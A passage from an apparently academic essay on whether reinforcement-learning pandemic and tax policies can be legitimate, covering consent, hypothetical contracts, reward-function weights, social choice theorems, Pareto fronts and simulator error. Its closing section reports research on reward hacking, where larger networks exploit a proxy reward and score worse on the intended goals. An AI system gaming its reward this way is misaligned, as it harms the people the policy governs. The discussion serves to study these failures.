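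A defender could answer that a published reward function is much less frightening than a dictator because it is fixed beforehand and applies the same formula to every region. Buchanan and Tullock expect general laws to impose lower external costs than laws that single people out. Vanberg quotes Buchanan as allowing people to delegate decisions to agents, provided the people remain the principals. A computing procedure could meet this condition if the regions kept the power to limit it and switch it off.

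The agreement would have to be real, with terms that people could enforce. Buchanan and Tullock's theory is vulnerable here because it assumes unanimity when people choose the basic rules. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, in a passage reproduced in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, complained that this assumption makes every later decision seem unanimous too, and so supports whatever government exists. According to Liberty Fund's discussion, the economist Leland Yeager loved to say that Buchanan's standard of "conceptual unanimity" meant "NOT unanimity".

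Buchanan and Tullock expect agreement on basic rules to be easier than agreement on particular decisions because people do not know whether a rule will help or hurt them later. The differences between the simulated regions would make their future roles fairly predictable, because hospitals and economies change slowly. People in the region with weak hospitals and a strong economy could foresee that a high α would bring it more travellers and more patients. Buchanan and Tullock admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society with lasting divisions in which one side starts with a clear advantage. But nobody knows where the next outbreak will begin. With payments to the regions that lose most, this uncertainty might be enough for a deal, much as uncertainty leads people to buy insurance.

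A computer might also strengthen the case for keeping vetoes. In this theory, people give up a veto only to save the cost of reaching agreement. If software found acceptable deals quickly enough to cut every decision-making cost in the table to a quarter, unanimity would become the rule with the lowest cost for vaccines as well, at 5 against 5.5 for four regions. Using a computer to find deals therefore has the opposite implication for consent from using it to replace them. Replacing them would not end the bargaining either, because the regions would first have to agree on the reward function.

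### Informed and voluntary

Even a signed agreement might not count as consent. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent to an automated decision system must be informed and voluntary, and that it is often neither. People frequently do not know that an organisation is using such a system, and many could not understand it if they did. To give informed consent, they would also need to know what data its designers used and how it is likely to affect them.

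Consent is voluntary only if people have reasonable alternatives. A criminal defendant cannot choose a court that doesn't use risk-assessment software. In other cases, every provider uses such a system, or the only one that doesn't is too far away. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid. They conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems.

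The lack of information may be easier to remedy than has been suggested. Patients validly consent to operations they could not perform, and a regional government with its own epidemiologists could study how a procedure had behaved in past outbreaks without following a neural network's arithmetic. Voluntary consent is harder to obtain, at least from residents. A person who opts out of a travel restriction can still infect others, so a restriction that anyone could decline would control very little.

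Moving away is not much of an alternative either. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock treat the freedom to move as a limit on what a local government can do to a person, since she can leave if she would lose more by staying. A closed border can remove that protection.

### The agreement people would have made

Some philosophers hold that people tacitly consent to an arrangement by accepting its benefits. But nobody can decline the benefit of a smaller epidemic, so enjoying it doesn't show agreement. That leaves hypothetical consent, the claim that people would have agreed under suitable conditions.

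The best-known version is Rawls's original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry describes it as a social contract in which free and equal people agree on the ground rules for living together. The parties do not know their own talents, tastes or convictions, so they cannot choose terms to suit themselves.

A defender of computed policies can use the idea by supposing that neither region in the border example knows which of the two it is. With an even chance of being either, each expects to gain (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 from closing the border, so both accept the closure without payment. The same reasoning supports maximising the sum of rewards across all five regions, if the parties have an equal chance of being any of them and care only about expected reward. Rawls thought the parties would be more cautious and accept inequalities only if these benefited the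 worst off.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answers in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, not knowing its value, and learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because she would have accepted that price on Monday. The hardy region is in the same position as the owner on Wednesday. It knows that it will lose 2 from the closure, and what it would have accepted in ignorance does not bind it.

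Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who gives blood to an unconscious man can defend herself by showing that he would have agreed, because this is evidence of what he wanted at the time. Residents of a region under lockdown, however, can say whether they consent, and some of them refuse.

Dworkin thinks that hypothetical agreement usually just draws attention to some other argument. If poker players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, one player may tell another that he would have agreed beforehand to abandon such a hand, but her real argument is that abandoning it is fair. Rawls's view is similar. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Rawls calls the agreement purely hypothetical and says that its conditions should interest us because we in fact accept them, or could come to accept them on reflection.

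Cynthia Stark defends hypothetical consent differently in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000). She says the usual objection is that hypothetical consent cannot create an obligation, but that this need not matter if a state's legitimacy is separate from its citizens' obligation to obey. But Dworkin also denies that others may enforce a rule against him merely because he would have agreed to it, so separating legitimacy from obligation does not fully answer him.

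Stark is also concerned with abstract principles, such as a right to own property, that many different and even incompatible laws could implement. The parties to a hypothetical contract might well agree that governments should restrict movement no more than an epidemic requires. It is much harder to believe that they would agree to admit 31% of travellers to one region and 85% to another. To defend those figures, a government would have to show that they are fair, which depends partly on who decided how much each region's losses count.

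## Whose values does the reward function express?

Suppose a government has two options for the coming winter. If it leaves everything open, 100 people will die and nobody will lose any income. If it imposes a lockdown, 20 people will die and residents will lose €400 million. The lockdown saves 80 lives at a cost of €5 million each. A program that maximises a reward function will choose the lockdown if its designers set the value of a life above €5 million, and will leave everything open if they set it lower.

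The designers must also decide whether a euro counts the same whoever loses it. If the losses fall on poor households, who need the money more, the designers might count each euro double. The lockdown then costs the equivalent of €800 million, and it is optimal only if they value a life at more than €10 million. The table shows the total loss, in millions of euros, for three possible weights.

| Weight on a life | Stay open | Lockdown | Lockdown, if income losses count double |
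|---|---|---|---|
| €3 million | 300 | 460 | 860 |
| €7 million | 700 | 540 | 940 |
| €12 million | 1,200 | 640 | 1,040 |

With the same forecasts and a life valued at €7 million, the program recommends a lockdown if every euro counts once and no lockdown if the losses count double.

Weighing lives raises the same problem as weighing euros. Suppose the people whom the lockdown would save have ten years left on average, and the government values a year of life at €125,000. Each then counts for €1.25 million, and at that value the government does not impose the lockdown. Someone with forty years left would count for €5 million.

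Vanadia and Shaw (2022), in *Utilitarianism on the front lines*, call choices like these "hidden assumptions", because models of public policy often contain them without stating them. Italian doctors had to make theirs explicit. In March 2020, Italy's society for anaesthesia and intensive care advised that hospitals might need an age limit for intensive care, to benefit as many people as possible. A protocol in Piedmont required patients to be under 80 or to score below five on an index of other illnesses. That month, the civil rights office of the US health department warned hospitals that the law protects people from "ruthless utilitarianism", and better epidemiology would not have resolved this disagreement.

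A single weight can move enormous sums. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, simulated the Covid-19 epidemic in the United States. The states and Washington, D.C. choose how strict their restrictions are, and the federal government chooses how much to pay each citizen. Every government scores its results by the formula

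$$F = \alpha H + (1-\alpha)E,$$

where H is an index of health, based on deaths, E is an index of the economy, and α is the weight on health. Trott and colleagues inferred each government's α from its record, by finding the value at which its actual policy scored best. With these weights, the learned federal policy paid out $35 billion on average. When they made the federal government care four times as much about health relative to the economy, it paid out $4.4 trillion. The real figure was $630 billion.

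Inferring the weights from a government's past decisions is a reasonable way to compare a learned policy with the real one by that government's own values. It cannot show that the learned policy is justified, because it assumes that those values were right. Trott and colleagues accept this and describe their work as "descriptive, not normative". Their results also depend on whose weights one uses. The learned policies raised welfare by 4.7% under the federal government's weights, but only 33 of the 51 state-level governments did better under their own weights.

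### From many people's interests to one number

Economists have tried to derive the form of a welfare function from more basic principles. The most important result in favour of adding things up is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It has three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles are consistent enough to fit an expected utility, meaning a number for each outcome, averaged over what chance might bring.
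2. The preferences that a government should act on are consistent in the same way.
3. If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the government.

Harsanyi proved that the government's score must then be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities (plus a constant, which makes no difference to any choice):

$$W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \cdots + w_nu_n$$

The proof begins with the third assumption, under which the government's score can depend only on people's utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes gives each person the average of her two utilities, and it must also give the government the average of its two scores. Only a formula without curves or kinks, such as a weighted sum, preserves averages in this way.

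This gives some support to Hu and colleagues' global reward, which is also a sum. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we also assume that the government prefers whatever everyone prefers, the weights can all be positive, but they could still be 1 for one person and 1,000 for another. Even equal weights have no clear meaning on their own, because the scale of a person's utility is arbitrary. If we multiply all of Anna's utilities by ten, they still describe the same preferences, and if we then divide her weight by ten, every decision stays the same. Before we can say that Anna and Ben count equally, we must decide what gain for Anna matches a given gain for Ben. Harsanyi thought people could judge this by imagining themselves in each other's place, and he favoured equal weights. But those judgements would be inputs to the computation, and people make them differently.

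Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that a government achieves little if it tries to avoid such comparisons by using only people's rankings of the options. Suppose three regions rank three measures as follows.

| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Stay open | Partial closure | Lockdown |
| East | Partial closure | Lockdown | Stay open |
| South | Lockdown | Stay open | Partial closure |

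Two of three regions prefer staying open to partial closure, two prefer partial closure to lockdown, and two prefer lockdown to staying open. No reward function can match these majorities, because staying open would have to score higher than partial closure, partial closure higher than lockdown, and lockdown higher than staying open.

Arrow proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. No rule can turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking while also meeting three conditions: it follows any preference that everyone shares, it compares two options only by how people rank those two, and it does not simply copy one person's ranking.

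*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites Arrow's theorem as showing that no mechanism can consistently combine individual preferences into one welfare function under a small set of reasonable conditions. This holds when the only inputs are rankings, as in Arrow's framework. A government that also compares how much each region would gain or lose can add up the results without contradiction. A collective reward function is therefore still possible, but no neutral procedure can derive one from rankings alone, so the government must make the comparisons that Harsanyi's weights require. The paper also points out that societies have become better off without ever agreeing on a welfare function, thanks to technology and to institutions that let people live with disagreement.

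### One economy, two measures of welfare

Research on taxation shows how the choice of welfare function changes a computed result. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a small simulated economy in which four or ten worker agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses, which earn some workers more than others. Another agent, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares. The workers use reinforcement learning to maximise their own utility, which rises with income and falls with labour, while the planner uses it to maximise social welfare.

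Zheng and colleagues defined social welfare in two ways. One is equality multiplied by productivity. The other is the average of the workers' utilities, each weighted by the inverse of that worker's pre-tax income. They call this second measure utilitarian, although classical utilitarians weight everyone's utility equally.

They compared the planner's taxes with having no taxes, with a version of the US federal schedule, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that is optimal in simpler economies. Saez's taxes always did better than the federal schedule on the inverse-income measure, but the federal schedule often did better on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The planner's taxes scored highest on whichever measure it had learned to maximise. With four workers, they beat Saez's by over 8% on the inverse-income measure and over 12% on equality times productivity.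 But with ten workers, the planner learned different taxes for each measure, and its rates were lower overall when it maximised equality times productivity. Rawat also observes that the ranking of tax schedules in this work depends on the welfare function chosen.

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reports that the learned taxes raised equality by 47% compared with no taxes and lowered productivity by 11%. The product of equality and productivity therefore rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). However, economics does not require the two to have equal weight. If welfare is equality to the power k times productivity, the learned taxes are better than none only when k is above about 0.3. Someone who gives equality less weight than that can accept every number in the simulation and should still prefer no taxes.

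The inverse-income weights are also a substantial moral choice. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses them again in a larger simulation, in which language models play up to a hundred workers whose skills and backgrounds match US census data. A worker who earns $20,000 counts ten times as much as one who earns $200,000. Many people would want to favour the poor to some extent, but the formula gives a low earner the same extra weight even if she earns little because she prefers short hours. People have long disagreed about whether justice allows her to count for more than a colleague with the same skills who works full time, and the formula assumes that it does.

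Economists who develop such methods usually make clear that the values must be chosen before the policy is learned. In *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026) start with policymakers who specify a welfare criterion, then ask how to learn the best policy from data. Their examples include the average outcome, the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality), the income of the poorer half relative to the average, and the burden on the patients who fare worst. A policy that is optimal by one criterion may not be optimal by another.

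### Computing a set of policies instead of one

Some researchers avoid choosing weights in advance by using multi-objective reinforcement learning. The reward is then a list of numbers, one for each objective, and the program looks for every efficient policy. A policy is efficient if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The results of these policies make up the Pareto front. In the winter example, both options are efficient, since one saves more lives and the other more income, so a multi-objective program would return both.

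*Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to Belgium's exit from its first lockdown, from May to August 2020. It uses an epidemic model that had informed Belgian policymakers. Each week, the program sets the share of normal contacts allowed at work, at school and in leisure time. The two objectives are to minimise hospital admissions (or, in another version, infections) and to minimise the number of social contacts people lose. A single neural network learns all the policies. Its inputs are the state of the epidemic, the number of weeks left and the combination of results the decision-maker wants, and its output is the action most likely to achieve that combination.

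The learned policies were better than almost all of a hundred fixed levels of restriction. For the same number of lost contacts, some of the learned policies prevented more than 20,000 hospital admissions. Under the strictest policies, each person lost over a thousand social contacts in four months. Reymond and colleagues leave the choice among these policies to decision-makers, who can see the expected losses under each one before choosing.

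Presenting a Pareto front of policies improves on presenting a single optimum. It exposes wasteful policies, which nobody has reason to defend whatever their values, and it stops designers from choosing among the rest in private. But the argument from optimality to legitimacy then loses its main premise. If efficiency were enough to justify a restriction, it would justify the strictest and loosest policies on the front equally well.

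Somebody still has to choose the objectives. Reymond and colleagues use lost contacts as a stand-in for the burden on society, so missing a parent's funeral counts the same as missing a sales meeting. Their simulation ends on 31 August, and some of the policies that minimise hospital admissions lift restrictions before the epidemic has died out. Admissions are rising again when the simulation stops, but the total by then is still low. Reymond and colleagues noticed this and advise careful interpretation. Leaving people out of the objectives has a similar effect. For example, the reward in Hu and colleagues' model ignores illness in the region where the outbreak starts.

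### What weighted sums miss

Many programs find their set of policies by trying different weights. Rawat describes a climate study called JUSTICE that does this with two objectives, lower global temperature and higher economic output. Its designers trained one policy for each of a hundred weightings and kept the policies that no other policy beat on both. Weighted sums are by far the most popular way to combine objectives, according to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a mathematical introduction to the field. However, some efficient policies are not optimal for any weights.

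Suppose a government has one field hospital and two towns that need it, one in the north and one in the south. If it sends the whole hospital north, the northern town gains 10 and the southern town gains nothing. Sending it south does the reverse. If it splits the hospital, each half will be short of specialists, so each town will gain only 4. The three outcomes, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), are all efficient.

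If the north has a weight of w and the south a weight of 1 − w, the three options score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two scores at least 5, so no weighting selects the split, even if the government wants both towns to get something. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) uses a statistical model to construct a similar case with three efficient policies, in which no weighted sum selects the policy that yields the highest value.

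Defenders of weighted sums can reasonably reply that the government could toss a coin between the north and the south. This gives each town 5 on average, which both should prefer to a guaranteed 4. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) contains a general proof that no policy beats a suitable random mixture of this kind on every objective. If only averages matter, weighted sums combined with coin tosses miss nothing of value.

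After the toss, however, one town has a hospital and the other has nothing. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) distinguishes two ways of scoring a policy that involves chance. One averages the outcomes for each objective, then applies the welfare function to those averages. The other applies the welfare function to each possible outcome, then averages the results. The paper recommends the second for cases like medical treatment, because each patient cares about her own result, not the average over many patients.

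The two methods always agree with a weighted sum, but they can disagree under the alternatives that researchers propose for fairness. *FairDICE* (2025) mentions several, including Nash welfare, which in effect multiplies the gains together, and max-min, which depends only on the smallest gain.

| Option | Average gain | Gains multiplied | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to one town | 5 | 0 | 0 |
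| Split | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Coin toss, scoring the averages | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Coin toss, scoring what happens | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The split scores higher on both fairness measures than sending the whole hospital to one town. Whether it also scores higher than the coin toss depends on whether a fair chance of the hospital is worth something to the town that loses. Harsanyi's theorem implies that, if the towns have equal weights, the toss is as good as sending the hospital north. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives the south a chance. Others would say that having had a chance does not help a patient in the south who dies.

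If the same choice comes up every week, the towns can take turns, although this doesn't help people who die in the first week. After two weeks each town has gained 10, whereas splitting the hospital twice would have given each 8. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that fair policies may need to keep track of what each party has already received. An ordinary policy depends only on the current state of the epidemic, so it cannot do this unless its designers add that history to the state.

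Public agencies face a related choice when they decide who gets scarce services. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares ranking groups with weighting them. Suppose 100 people have a high need for a shelter bed and another 100 have a lower need. With 150 beds, ranking gives a bed to everyone in the first group and half of the second. With 50, it gives a bed to half of the first group and nobody in the second. If the agency instead weights the groups 60% and 40%, people in the first group are one and a half times as likely to get a bed in both cases. Moon and Guha show that, under ranking, the relative gap between groups can grow without limit as resources run short. An agency can reasonably choose to serve the neediest first or to avoid excluding any group, but these aims call for different algorithms.

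### Learning the weights from people

Designers could learn the weights from the people whom the policy will affect, instead of setting them according to their own values. This would be better than having a few programmers guess, but the designers would still have to decide whose preferences to use, whether to take them as they are, and how to combine them.

The second of these decisions matters because people's preferences depend on what they know and what they are used to. In Lammers and colleagues' experiment, Americans supported a lockdown more after working through the growth in cases step by step, so a survey would have produced different weights before and after the exercise. Economists often infer the value of a life from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. Rich people can pay more, so this method gives their lives a higher weight unless somebody corrects for income,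 and any correction is another value judgement.

The rule for combining preferences can reverse the result even if everyone is well informed. Suppose that 60% of residents value a life at €2 million and 40% value it at €12 million. The mean is €6 million, which is above the €5 million threshold in the winter example, so a government using the mean would lock down. A government using the median, which is €2 million, would not. Using the mean gives more influence to people with extreme views and gives everyone a reason to exaggerate. Using the median leaves out how strongly the minority feels. Both rules use everybody's answers and have respectable defenders.

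Developers of AI systems have the same problem, and they have worked on it a great deal recently. The usual way to align a language model with human values is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, developers train a scoring function to predict these judgements, and the model then learns to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the research, objects that this merges conflicting judgements into one collective preference and obscures how the conflicts were resolved. (Training on votes instead would still require a rule for counting them.)

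*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes a more open method. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the outcome, such as the age of the patient who receives a kidney. A designer can then use any policy's average effect on those features to work out how well off it leaves each person. The designer can also set a limit on how much any individual or group may lose and find the policy that maximises total welfare within that limit. The paper tests such limits on people's real preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems (in which one must choose whom a runaway tram will kill).

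A limit on losses would address a common complaint about adding up rewards, that a large enough total can outweigh any harm to a few people. It also makes the value judgement visible, because anyone can read the limit and dispute it. Choosing the limit is still a value judgement, however. A limit of €2,000 per household would permit some lockdowns that a limit of €1,000 would forbid, and the choice also affects the people whom those lockdowns would protect.

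Most people may also be wrong. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that human preferences are evidence for how an AI system should behave but not the final standard, since a system can reflect majority values while placing serious burdens on minorities. It adds that one moderate answer can conceal several groups with incompatible values, as in the example above, where no resident values a life at €6 million. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) is more hopeful that methods from social choice theory can balance the interests of majorities and minorities, provided people can see how their values count towards the result. But it warns that one action may express several values at once, which makes them hard to infer from behaviour. A man who stays at home during an outbreak might be protecting his mother, obeying the law or avoiding his colleagues, and each motive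 suggests a different weight.

Learning from preferences is a good way to find out what people care about and how much they disagree. The designers make a separate decision about how to handle that disagreement when they choose a rule for combining preferences.

### Reasons that everyone could accept

Another defence of the weights appeals to public justification. A government might not need to show that people already agree with a weight if it can defend it with reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Philosophers call these public reasons, an idea that comes mainly from Rawls.

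As Stone and Mittelstadt explain it, Rawls starts from reasonable citizens. Such citizens propose only rules they would endorse themselves, and they recognise that sensible people will disagree about difficult moral questions because the questions are complex and people's experiences differ. He therefore ties legitimate power to a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Officials must be able to defend those essentials by appealing to common sense, widely shared beliefs and uncontroversial science. They cannot appeal to a religious doctrine, even if it is true, because reasonable people may reject it.

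Reuben Binns applied this idea to algorithms in 2018. He argued that when the people who run an automated system disagree with the people subject to its decisions, public reason can provide common ground and limit what counts as a legitimate decision. Applied to a reward function, public reason would prevent a ministry from giving less weight to the deaths of religious minorities, or from counting a closed church as no loss because the ministry's officials are atheists. The ministry would also have to give an acceptable reason for leaving anyone's illness out of the total.

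Stone and Mittelstadt object that public reason cannot settle most of the choices that designers face. Rawls meant it for fundamental matters such as basic rights and the structure of government, and thought that many political questions, perhaps most, lie outside these. Public reasons also have to be complete, meaning that they can settle most of the questions they are applied to, but they often can't settle details. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Its designers must decide how many harmless people it may flag as dangerous for each dangerous person it identifies. Reasonable people will disagree about this because the answer depends on contested judgements about how prison affects people and how much crime harms a community.

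They allow two exceptions. Public reason may be complete enough when the people affected share many beliefs, or when a system has become part of the basic structure of society, as the philosopher Iason Gabriel has argued some have. Lockdowns arguably come under the second exception. Rawls wanted a constitution to protect freedom of movement, so whether a government may confine people at all is a suitable question for public reason. This partly meets the objection. But public reason, like a hypothetical contract, supports only the general demand that a lockdown be no harsher than necessary. It can hardly settle whether a life should count for €4 million or €6 million, and the result in the winter example depends on which figure is used.

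Public reason can still be useful even if it only narrows the range. Suppose that nobody could reasonably value a life at less than €2 million or more than €20 million. On any reasonable valuation, a ventilation programme that saves lives at €1 million each would then be worth its cost, and a closure that costs €50 million per life would not. A program could test for such cases by computing the best policy for many weights across the range. If the best policy were the same each time, the dispute over weights would not affect the choice. A computed policy is easiest to justify in these cases, which may be common for cheap precautions. The winter lockdown is not one of them, because its threshold is €5 million or €10 million, depending on how the income losses count, and both figures fall within the range.

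Followers of Rawls can also point out that his principle applies to the constitution, not to every number in a budget. Governments choose between reasonable weights whenever they decide how much to spend on road safety, and few people think these decisions need universal agreement. If a legislature with the proper constitutional powers chose to value a life at €7 million, the choice could be legitimate even if many reasonable citizens preferred another figure. That seems right, but the legitimacy would then come from the legislature's right to choose. Another figure within the reasonable range, and the different optimal policy it produced, would have been just as legitimate.

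## Is a policy that is optimal in a model optimal in the world?

Suppose a legislature legitimately sets the weights in a reward function, and a ministry uses them to compute a lockdown policy. That policy may still not be the best one for the country, for three reasons. Training may not have found the policy that is optimal in the model. The model may be wrong about how the disease spreads or how people react to restrictions. And the reward function may leave out something people care about, however well it balances the things it includes.

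### How close training comes to the optimum

A program that solves the Bellman equation exactly knows the value of every state, but a neural network only estimates these values. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the true value, and the ministry uses the estimates to look one week ahead and choose an action. The errors can make a worse action look better by at most γε and the right action look worse by at most γε, so one choice costs the ministry at most 2γε. It may repeat the mistake every week, which gives a total loss of at most

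$$2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots) = \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99. The higher figure is more realistic for a government that decides every week and cares about next year, because at γ = 0.99 a loss a year away counts about 59% as much as a loss today.

The formula gives the worst case, and the real loss can be much smaller. In the example of the ministry that restricts travel when infections are high, estimates within 2.5 points of the true values still produce the optimal policy, although the formula allows a loss of up to 45 points. But if the estimates can be wrong by 3 points, the ministry might never restrict travel. Its expected total from a high week would then fall from −51.8 to −67.3.

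Researchers usually don't know ε for a deep neural network. To measure it, they would need the true values, and they use a network because they cannot compute those values. They can check how closely the estimates satisfy the Bellman equation in situations that came up in the simulator, but the guarantee depends on the largest error across all situations.

Training many times and keeping the best result does not guarantee an optimal policy either. Khatami and Gopalappa, in *Deep reinforcement learning framework for controlling infectious disease outbreaks*, computed lockdowns for two places connected by travel. They trained the program 100 times for each scenario, from different random starting points, and kept the policy with the highest expected reward. They acknowledge that their method "does not guarantee reaching the optimal solution", but suggest that similar results from many runs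 make optimality more likely. That is reasonable up to a point, but runs that share a network design and training method can all miss the same policies.

Choosing the best run can also make a policy look better than it is. If ten policies are equally good and their measured scores differ only by random noise, the highest score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Hu and colleagues, who kept the best of ten runs in their regional travel model, could correct for this by testing the chosen policy in fresh simulations. Those tests would not show whether a better policy exists that none of the ten runs found.

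This is probably the least serious of the three problems. A ministry can run the learned policy and its rivals in the same simulator and see which does best. It can also estimate the most that the learned policy could be improved by solving an easier problem, in which the government knows the outcome of every chance event in advance. No real policy can beat the best score in that easier problem, so a learned policy that comes close to it must be nearly optimal for the model.

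### From a simulated town to a real one

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduced PandemicSimulator, which models each person separately and which later researchers have often used. In the main experiments, a thousand people follow hourly schedules that take them to work, school, shops and hair salons, and some break the rules. The hospital has room for ten critically ill patients. Every day the government sees hospital numbers and test results, some of them false, and decides whether to tighten, relax or keep its five-stage restrictions. The reward is lower when critical patients exceed the hospital's capacity and when restrictions are stricter.

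Kompella and colleagues compared the learned policy with several hand-designed rules. The best of these imposed the strictest stage once ten people were infected, kept it for 30 days, then moved down a stage every ten days. Over 30 simulated epidemics, the learned policy did better on every measure they used. It also worked well in a simulated town of 10,000 people, which suggests it did not depend on the size of the town. But the simulation of the larger town used the same assumptions about the disease and people's behaviour.

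In their ethics statement, Kompella and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They warn that the simulator has many free parameters that "can dramatically affect its behavior". They say that anyone using it for real decisions must first calibrate these parameters to the community's history, with help from local experts, and that even then its projections would be approximate. Some of the parameters, such as how fast the virus spreads in grocery stores and how much masks help, were still poorly known when they wrote.

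A simulator calibrated to past data may still be wrong about the effects of a new policy. If a town closed its shops and offices on the same day and deaths then fell, a simulator in which most people catch the virus in shops can reproduce that history, and so can one in which most people catch it in offices. But the two will predict very different outcomes if only the shops reopen, which is what a ministry needs to know. Optimisation makes such errors more dangerous, because a program that searches for the highest score will tend to find policies whose benefits the simulator overestimates.

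Khatami and Gopalappa's study shows how sensitive an optimum can be to a single parameter. When they modelled one place on its own, aiming to protect the economy and keep hospitals within capacity, the best policy cut contacts by 50% on 62 days and by 25% on 46 days. They then varied the transmission rate by up to about 9% in either direction, to represent uncertainty about a single strain of the virus, and found the policy robust only from 4.06% below the original value to 0.401% above it. The next rate up that they tested was 2.6% above the original, so the true upper limit lies between 0.401% and 2.6%. The best policy also depended on the neighbours. If 10% of people travelled between this place and a second one whose government did nothing, the best policy was to cut contacts by 75% on 57 days.

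A policy can stop being optimal without becoming bad. If the virus spreads 3% faster than expected and the old policy is only slightly worse than the new optimum, a government has little reason to worry. It can then claim only that its policy is reasonably good over a range of plausible conditions, which is a sensible aim but a weaker claim than optimality. To establish even this, it has to test the policy across the whole range.

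Recent work has tried to make the tests more realistic. In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) trained a program on pandemic data from 186 countries and compared its choices with those of real governments. The program restricted gatherings and suspended flights in 57% of cases, only suspended flights in another 41%, and never chose a strict lockdown. Governments neither restricted gatherings nor suspended flights in 57% of cases, and used a wide variety of measures in the rest. After 100 simulated weeks, the program had earned a cumulative reward of about 12.5%, against 9.5% for the governments.

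Abdollahi and colleagues caution that their program learned from the complete record of the pandemic, while governments had to act without knowing what would happen. They also warn that a program trained in a simulator may learn quirks that exist only in the simulation.

The reward also gives reason for doubt, because it counts infections, deaths and recoveries but includes no penalty for restrictions. If the program had learned that strict lockdowns reduce infections most, nothing in the reward would have led it to avoid them. It probably avoided them because governments tend to impose strict lockdowns when an epidemic is getting worse, so in the data they often coincide with rising infections. Hospitals can similarly look dangerous to someone who considers only death rates, because their patients are already ill.

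Venugopalan, Deshkar and colleagues (2026), in *Neetyabhas*, include errors in the simulation itself. Their government has inaccurate figures for infections, hospital patients and poverty, and its measures do not always work as intended. A thousand simulated people also make their own decisions about masks, vaccination and shopping. The learned policies still controlled the epidemic, with masks and vaccination the most promising measures. Venugopalan and colleagues criticise earlier studies for assuming precise data and perfect execution. (This is a little unfair to PandemicSimulator, with its false test results and people who break the rules.)

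Training with errors makes a policy less fragile, and any serious attempt to use one should include it. But it prepares the policy only for the kinds of error the designers thought of. Training with noisy infection figures, for example, does not prepare it for a new variant that escapes immunity, or for a population that stops cooperating after a political scandal.

### What the reward leaves out

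Even with a perfect simulator, the optimal policy could be bad in the world if the reward omitted something important. The program would give the missing good no weight and sacrifice any amount of it for a slightly higher score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a program does well on the reward its designers wrote but badly on what they wanted.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used PandemicSimulator with data from Austin, Texas. They defined a "true" reward that combined public health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions, then trained neural networks of different sizes on a proxy reward that left out the political cost. Larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, and at a certain size the true reward dropped sharply.

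The larger network controlled the epidemic better than a smaller one by imposing restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. But this meant restricting people when there were few visible signs of infection, and Pan and colleagues point out that this may lead to public unrest.

It is debatable whether the larger network's policy was worse. People underestimate exponential growth, so their anger at an early lockdown may rest on a mistake. If the lockdown saves lives and shortens the restrictions, one could argue that the proxy was right and that the government should ignore the political cost. But angry people may stop complying, and then the lockdown will not have the effects the simulator predicts. Those who care about legitimacy will also think that the objections of the people under restriction matter in themselves. The "true" reward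 in the experiment is just another formula the researchers wrote, so it cannot settle which policy was better. The experiment shows that leaving out one consideration can change a policy a great deal, and that a more powerful program can make the result worse.

Not every mistake in the reward has this effect. Pan and colleagues also trained programs on a reward that included every goal but gave too little weight to health, and the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. Five of the nine faulty rewards they tested, in areas from traffic to blood glucose control, led to a fall in the true reward.

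Khatami and Gopalappa report a more drastic example. When the objective included only the economy and hospital capacity, restrictions ended by day 209 of the 400-day simulation and about 79% of the population caught the disease. When they added deaths, the best policy kept restrictions in place for all 400 days. A government that left deaths out because hospital capacity seemed a good enough stand-in for health would have had a very different epidemic.

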